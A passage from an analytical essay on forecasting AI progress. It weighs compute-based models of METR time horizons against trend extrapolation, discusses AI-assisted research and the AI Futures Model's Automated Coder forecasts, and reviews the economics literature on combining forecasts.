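Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They scaled the growth of the time horizon in proportion to compute growth and compared the result with a continued trend. In their projection, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% success by seven years.

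The delay is longer at 80% because AI agents reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. If growth drops to half its old pace at the start of 2028, a milestone that was on trend for the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that was on trend for the start of 2033 arrives five years late.

The levelling off in the model families would lengthen the delays. When the researchers let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. A small bend in a curve fitted to 30 points can evidently affect the forecast as much as the slowdown in compute does.

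The published dates are outdated. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 would have given a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in January 2028, but METR estimated in its November 2026 update that recent models were already at about that level. A working month is two doublings longer, so even at the old seven-month pace, agents would reach it around the end of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins. A slowdown from 2028 would therefore mostly delay tasks longer than a month. Going from a month of work to a year of work takes about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months and more than four if it doubles every fourteen.

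### Compute, algorithms and time rose together

Compute grew steadily along with other factors, so past data do not show how much of the progress compute caused. This makes the model's premises hard to test and backtests inconclusive.

Forecasts for a freeze in compute can differ greatly depending on how the forecaster divides credit for past progress between compute and algorithms. Suppose compute has grown 3.8-fold a year and the horizon has doubled every seven months. If γ is 0.45, algorithms must have improved about 3.6-fold a year. The table shows what would happen over the next five years if training and experimental compute both stopped growing today. The last row uses 0.95 for λ/β and assumes that doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of algorithmic progress (λ = 1).

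| Method of forecasting | Growth in the time horizon over five years |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend against the date | 380-fold |
| Hold compute fixed, and let algorithms improve at their old rate | 18-fold |
| Hold compute fixed, and let algorithms improve by Whitfill and colleagues' second equation | 2.4-fold |

All three methods match the past equally well. In the third, algorithmic progress falls to 43% of its old pace after a year and 13% after five, as improvements become harder to find with the same number of experiments. The proportional rule would predict no growth because it describes long-run growth, so it is a better guide to a gradual slowdown than to a sudden freeze.

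If compute sometimes grows faster or slower than its trend, a regression can separate the effect of compute from that of time, but not precisely. If compute and time have correlation r, the variance of the estimated effect of compute is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The variance is about 5 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as large at 0.99.

Ho and colleagues tried a regression of this kind on their general capability scores. Capability rose by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.46. The compute needed for a given capability fell about 20-fold a year, compared with sixfold by their main method, and they warned that some gains from compute might be counted as gains from algorithms, or the reverse. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so by this regression, roughly two thirds of that growth would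 continue if compute were frozen, with a range from 53% to 84%. These shares assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute.

#### Developers choose their compute

Even a large sample with widely varying compute could mislead a forecaster. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, a regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a developer lead the field with less data, the regression overestimates that progress.

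Whitfill simulated the problem using real dates and real amounts of training data, with true progress set at 45% a year. When algorithm quality was positively correlated with the amount of data (0.5), the regression estimated only 16.5% a year. When the correlation was negative (−0.5), it estimated 93%. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated algorithms differ between developers.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is large in practice. In controlled experiments, the exponent relating loss to training data is about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated about 0.04 from published models. Taken at face value, this difference would mean the study overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill treats the ninefold figure as a first guess, since the two estimates could differ for other reasons, such as model size.

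The same problem affects estimates that attribute most progress to compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the best MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30% to 85% between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. It would have reached only about 47% with the shared algorithmic progress they estimate and no increase in compute. They conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth does. But developers may have used their largest budgets on the models they expected to do best, and developers found the shared improvements while their budgets for experiments were growing.

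### Would algorithms keep improving?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress and that researchers, human or AI, never limit it. In an appendix, they relax this assumption by letting staff contribute too, with a weight of about two thirds. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

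That change is small partly because staff grew slowly in their data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites staff growth of two- to threefold a year at the leading companies, which would make the reduction about 36–40%. The appendix's formula and the main model differ more if compute stops growing entirely. With staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, the formula predicts that the horizon would double about every five years in the long run, while the main model predicts no growth.

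#### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could change the answer much more. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress could speed up without any growth in compute or human labour. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Past data suggest that after each such doubling, research effort must double to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. The models would have to supply that extra effort, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

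So far, the gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That is a productivity gain of 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort about 1.5-fold. Progress without more compute would still slow, though less than in a model that leaves out AI researchers.

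Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the benefit per point to rise. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the gain passed 15% a point, progress would accelerate even if compute were frozen, and horizon growth would no longer be proportional to compute growth. But AI researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. If experiments can't keep up, many capable AI researchers may add little. An earlier attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

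#### Algorithms that only help at scale

Better algorithms may also help little without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for grew with compute, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that such gains would have been much smaller if compute had not increased.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 has no effect unless compute rises too. In this case, a cap on compute would eventually stop progress, however many researchers a company employed.

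However, they suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. Under a lasting cap, developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale. Data from a period of rapid compute growth may therefore understate what researchers could achieve under a cap, which is the Lucas critique applied to AI research.

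### The acceleration of 2024 and 2025

The forum post from early 2026 that predicted a slowdown also argued that capabilities must depend less on compute than researchers had believed. Time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, while compute was still growing three- to fourfold. The post attributed this to companies' ability to discover methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that bring large gains using a fraction of total training compute.

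The acceleration is a problem for the proportional rule. Under that rule, the doubling time would fall from seven months to the 3.6 months in METR's latest update only if compute growth rose from 3.8-fold to nearly 14-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists an estimate from November 2026 that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Falling prices per operation make compute grow faster than spending, but probably not fast enough to reach nearly 14-fold a year.

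A freeze in compute could still slow progress considerably. Compute for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total training compute because it started as a very small share of the total, a point the post partly makes. If that share rose from 1% to 30% in two years while total training compute grew fourfold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would grow about 22-fold a year. After that, it could not grow much faster than the total for long, so the total would again determine the pace. Compute used while answering is another input that grew quickly, and Whitfill and colleagues' figures leave it out.

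This reply implies a slowdown that had still not appeared by November 2026. That counts somewhat against it, though nobody outside the companies knows how large that share has become. The fast growth of the last two years shows that the proportional rule leaves out something important, but it does not show whether the missing factor would persist if chips were limited.

### Evidence that could separate the effects

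Testing more model families would improve the estimate of γ, the direct effect of training compute. METR could run its tasks on several sizes of newer open-weight models, including some trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. This is probably the cheapest improvement, but it would not measure how experimental compute affects algorithms.

The evidence on that effect from developers with little compute is disputed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models despite US export controls on chips, critics said the controls had forced it to become more efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this argument, because American companies also keep getting more from a given amount of compute.

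The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives the critics little support. DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, the smallest advantage among ten major developers. DeepSeek ranked near the middle when only larger models were compared. These estimates are rough and exclude the reasoning models that made DeepSeek famous.

A single company's progress is a poor guide to what would happen under a worldwide compute limit, because a company with few chips can adopt methods that others discovered with many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rightly distinguishes two questions, whether models would keep improving if all compute were frozen and whether advances made at low compute also work at high compute. DeepSeek's record is evidence mainly about the second.

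A real slowdown would be the most direct test, but there has not been one yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Comparing companies could provide a weaker test. If research compute grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, the proportional rule would predict that time horizons take about 26% longer to double at OpenAI. But the published figures also include the cost of serving customers, and a difference of that size would be hard to detect because individual time horizons are uncertain.

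Whitfill recommends looking for events that change a developer's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. Delays to data centres might qualify. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Researchers could compare the progress of companies that lost capacity this way with that of companies that didn't, as long as the affected companies could not rent chips elsewhere.

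An experiment inside an AI company would give a clearer answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measuring how much each team improves the algorithms. Because this is expensive, they propose replacing some human researchers with AI agents. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but they would address how experimental compute affects algorithmic progress, on which the Llama and Qwen models provide no evidence.

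## Evidence on combining the two kinds of forecast

Past data don't show how much of AI progress came from compute, so a forecaster may want to combine a structural chain with a direct extrapolation. The simplest way is to average them. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

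### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives weight w to the chain and 1 − w to the direct extrapolation. Neither is too high or too low on average, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ. The combined error then has variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

which is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the chain forecasts a time horizon with an error of 0.4 powers of ten (a factor of about 2.5), and the direct extrapolation forecasts it with an error of 0.3 (a factor of 2).

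| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the chain | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.288 | 0.304 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.300 | 0.328 |
| 0.9 | −53% | 0.284 | 0.341 |

If the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, the best mix gives the less accurate forecast about a third of the weight, and an equal mix is almost as accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, an equal mix is slightly less accurate than the direct extrapolation alone. The two are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.46.

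If the correlation between the two forecasts' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 0.75, the best weight on the forecast made through training compute becomes negative. The combined forecast then lies outside the range between the two, beyond the better one. Few forecasters know the sizes of their errors well enough to risk using a negative weight.

No choice of weights removes a bias that both forecasts share. If both are too low by a factor of two, so is every weighted average of them on this scale.

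### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed about two decades of research and found almost unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, often with just a simple average. One case in the review resembles the choice between a chain and a trend. Nelson and Cooper, who had tested large economic models against autoregressions, also combined econometric forecasts with those from a time-series model. The combination had significantly lower error than the econometric forecasts alone, which had evidently missed some information in the past values of the series. This doesn't show that the combination also beat the time-series model alone.

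Larger contests had similar results. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations* that a simple average beat the individual methods in a 1982 competition on 1,001 series. In a recent competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

In theory, weights estimated from past errors should do better than equal weights, but they often do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's optimal weights as performing poorly in practice.

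Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain this by the error in the weights themselves. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is unrelated to the current forecasts, it adds

Var(w) × Var(difference between the two forecasts)

to the variance of the combined error. With uncorrelated errors of 0.4 and 0.3, the best weights have a variance of 0.0576 and equal weights 0.0625. The forecasts differ with a variance of 0.25, so the advantage disappears once the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.14. A forecaster would need about a dozen earlier pairs of forecasts, with errors unrelated from one pair to the next, to estimate the weight that precisely. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, which leaves room for only three separate two-year forecasts.

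Correlations are also hard to estimate, and Clemen reports that forecasters usually do better to ignore them when setting weights. In the example, ignoring a true correlation of 0.5 would raise the chain's weight from 23% to 36%, but the error only from 0.288 to 0.292. Because accuracy changes so little with the weights, it is hard to tell which weights are best. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before a test can detect a meaningful difference in accuracy.

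### Pools with changing weights

Economists also combine whole probability distributions into prediction pools. If one model gives an outcome a probability of 10% and another gives it 30%, a pool with equal weights gives it 20%. When the two forecasts are far apart, the pool has two peaks. Averaging the two predicted dates or scores instead produces a value between the peaks, where both models assign little probability.

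The best weights can change over time. In 2012 Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha combined a DSGE model, which is built from economic theory, with a Bayesian vector autoregression, and let the weights depend on the state of the economy. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) lists their work among several methods that economists developed because a model's accuracy changes with conditions.

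*Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014) combined forecasts from two DSGE models, one with credit markets and one without. The weights adjusted promptly when conditions changed, and the real-time forecasts were better than those from equal weights or fixed optimal weights. This is good evidence for changing the weights over time, but little evidence about combining theory with fitted trends, because both models were based on theory.

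Economic forecasters can use recent errors to update the weights on their models every quarter, but someone making a two-year forecast of AI has to wait two years to score it. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) describes an alternative that weights each model by how well it performed in the past under conditions similar to the present. For one of the US series tested, two pools of this kind beat a pool with fixed optimal weights. But AI has had no earlier period of slow compute growth from which to learn such weights.

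### A hybrid: the AI Futures Model

A forecaster can also build the chain and the trend into one model, which produces a single forecast. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has built the most prominent model of this kind. It forecasts when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, the starting point is METR's trend. The calculation has four steps:

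1. Convert the trend in time horizons from release dates to effective compute.
2. Extend it to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, which gives the effective compute required.
3. Project effective compute from a leading company's computing power and research staff, including the speed-up as AI takes over more of the coding.
4. Find the date on which the projection reaches the requirement.

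For example, suppose the horizon has to double six more times and each doubling requires five times as much effective compute. The six doublings would take about 3.6 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and six years if it grows fivefold. Extrapolating the horizon's trend over time would give the same answer in both cases.

The hybrid forecast still depends on the shape of the extrapolated trend. If each doubling takes 10% less growth in log effective compute than the one before, the two estimates fall to 2.8 and 4.7 years.

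#### Forecasts and revisions

With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, the December 2025 version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the date to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another builder, had a median of late 2029.

Three months later, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had switched to METR's newer task set, added recent models and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80%-success horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

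An earlier revision came mostly from changes to the model's structure. Between April and December 2025, the forecast for a slightly stronger milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with median parameters. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before the milestone, partly because the builders found an error in the old model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff and the inclusion of experimental compute each added another year. A new measurement or a changed equation can therefore move a hybrid forecast by years.

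#### Criticism and the August version

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa objected that the model behind Kokotajlo's forecast has 33 parameters and is far too sensitive to the one that controls the bend in the horizon trend. Kokotajlo had also written that he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. Replacing the bent trend with an exponential one moved his model forecast five years later, to 2034.

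Kwa built an alternative model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of effective compute. Its median date for 99% automation was 2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. But Kwa took the parameter values partly from other models of the same kind, so the similar result is weaker support for the larger model than it seems.

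In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, to which the project gives the most weight, uses coding uplift (u), the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. For a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

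The project runs the three methods separately, and each forecaster chooses the weights for pooling the results. Since August, the project has stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible, without government action to slow it. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

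Adjustments like Halstead's and Lifland's may correct real faults, but this kind of blending has a discouraging record. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* compared methods on 68 monthly series and found that averaging forecasts worked far better than merging them by unsystematic judgement.

### How independent are the two forecasts?

The three methods in the August model gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took some confidence from this because they gave "basically the same answer, independently". Revenue and uplift come from different data than time horizons, so the agreement offers some support for the estimated requirement. But all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, and if effective compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to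 look at the results while choosing them, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simplified uplift model.

Sarma and colleagues similarly describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models as independent, and so treat their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. But the experts and traders can read the compute-centric models and follow the same benchmark results, so one misleading result could shift all three forecasts.

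A chain and a trend for AI capabilities overlap in at least three ways:

- They often end in the same measure. If METR has misjudged the length of its longest tasks, both forecasts of the time horizon will be wrong in the same direction.
- Forecasters usually calibrate the chain on the trend. The AI Futures Project notes that effective compute can't even be defined without some measure of capability.
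- Compute growth lies behind both. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so a forecaster extending either one would have drawn nearly the same line.

Using a different capability measure removes only part of the overlap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. A forecast that averaged the two earlier trends would therefore have been too low for both measures.

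The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much the overlap between the two forecasts limits the gain from combining them. Their forecasts through the first principal component missed by 10.5 points when based on compute and by 8.2 when based on release date. Both used the same curve to convert the component into a score, and that curve alone missed by 6.8 points. If that part of the error is common to both forecasts and the rest is unrelated, their errors have a correlation of 0.54. An equal average would then miss by 8.2 points, the same as the date-based forecast alone, and the best weights would reduce the error only to 7.9. The figures cover somewhat different sets of models, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

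### Disagreement as a warning

Even if averaging the two forecasts improves accuracy little, comparing them can reveal that something has changed. If their errors have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.36. A gap above 0.72, or a factor of about five, should then occur about 5% of the time. A gap that large suggests that the forecaster has overlooked a change or underestimated one of the errors.

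This warning can come years before any result. If a forecaster learns that compute growth is about to halve, and the chain then implies a doubling time of 14 months instead of seven, the two forecasts will differ by a factor of five for a date less than three years away. Because the cause of the gap is known, it's better to give both forecasts, with a probability for the slowdown, than to average them.

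Agreement is much less informative, because the two forecasts match almost automatically while compute stays on its trend.

#### Moving weight when compute leaves its trend

A forecaster could apply the idea of a local pool by giving the chain more weight the further compute moves from its past trend. The direct extrapolation ignores compute, so its error should grow with that distance. Under Whitfill and colleagues' central values, a tenfold shortfall in compute eventually lowers the time horizon by a factor of about 7.5, or 0.88 powers of ten. In the table, this reduction is an extra error in the direct extrapolation, while the chain's error stays at 0.4 and the part of the error common to both is unchanged.

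| Compute at the target date | Error of the direct extrapolation | Best weight on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 0.30 | 23% |
| 3.2 times below trend | 0.53 | 69% |
| 10 times below trend | 0.93 | 89% |

If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would be a factor of 3.2 below its earlier trend after 20 months and a factor of 10 below after 40.

These weights probably favour the chain too much, because nobody has tested such a chain during a slowdown. Algorithms might improve faster than it predicts, for instance. If the chain's error doubled to 0.8 at a tenfold shortfall, its best weight would be 58% instead of 89%. The rule also does nothing when progress changes for a reason other than compute growth, as probably happened when reasoning models appeared in 2024.

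### No scored combination for AI

No published study appears to combine a compute-based forecast with a direct extrapolation of AI capabilities and score the result. Pimpale and colleagues scored their six methods separately. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but this estimate measures the pace of one scenario and does not test the weights in the project's current model. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

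Kwa thought a backtest of the eight-parameter model was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. A backtest is feasible for benchmark scores, because Pimpale and colleagues have training compute, release dates and scores for 38 models. A researcher could average their existing forecasts in pairs and test the averages on the same later models. The test should also include pairs of forecasts that both start from the release date. If averaging improves those forecasts as much as it improves the pairs that include compute, the gain comes from averaging rather than from compute.
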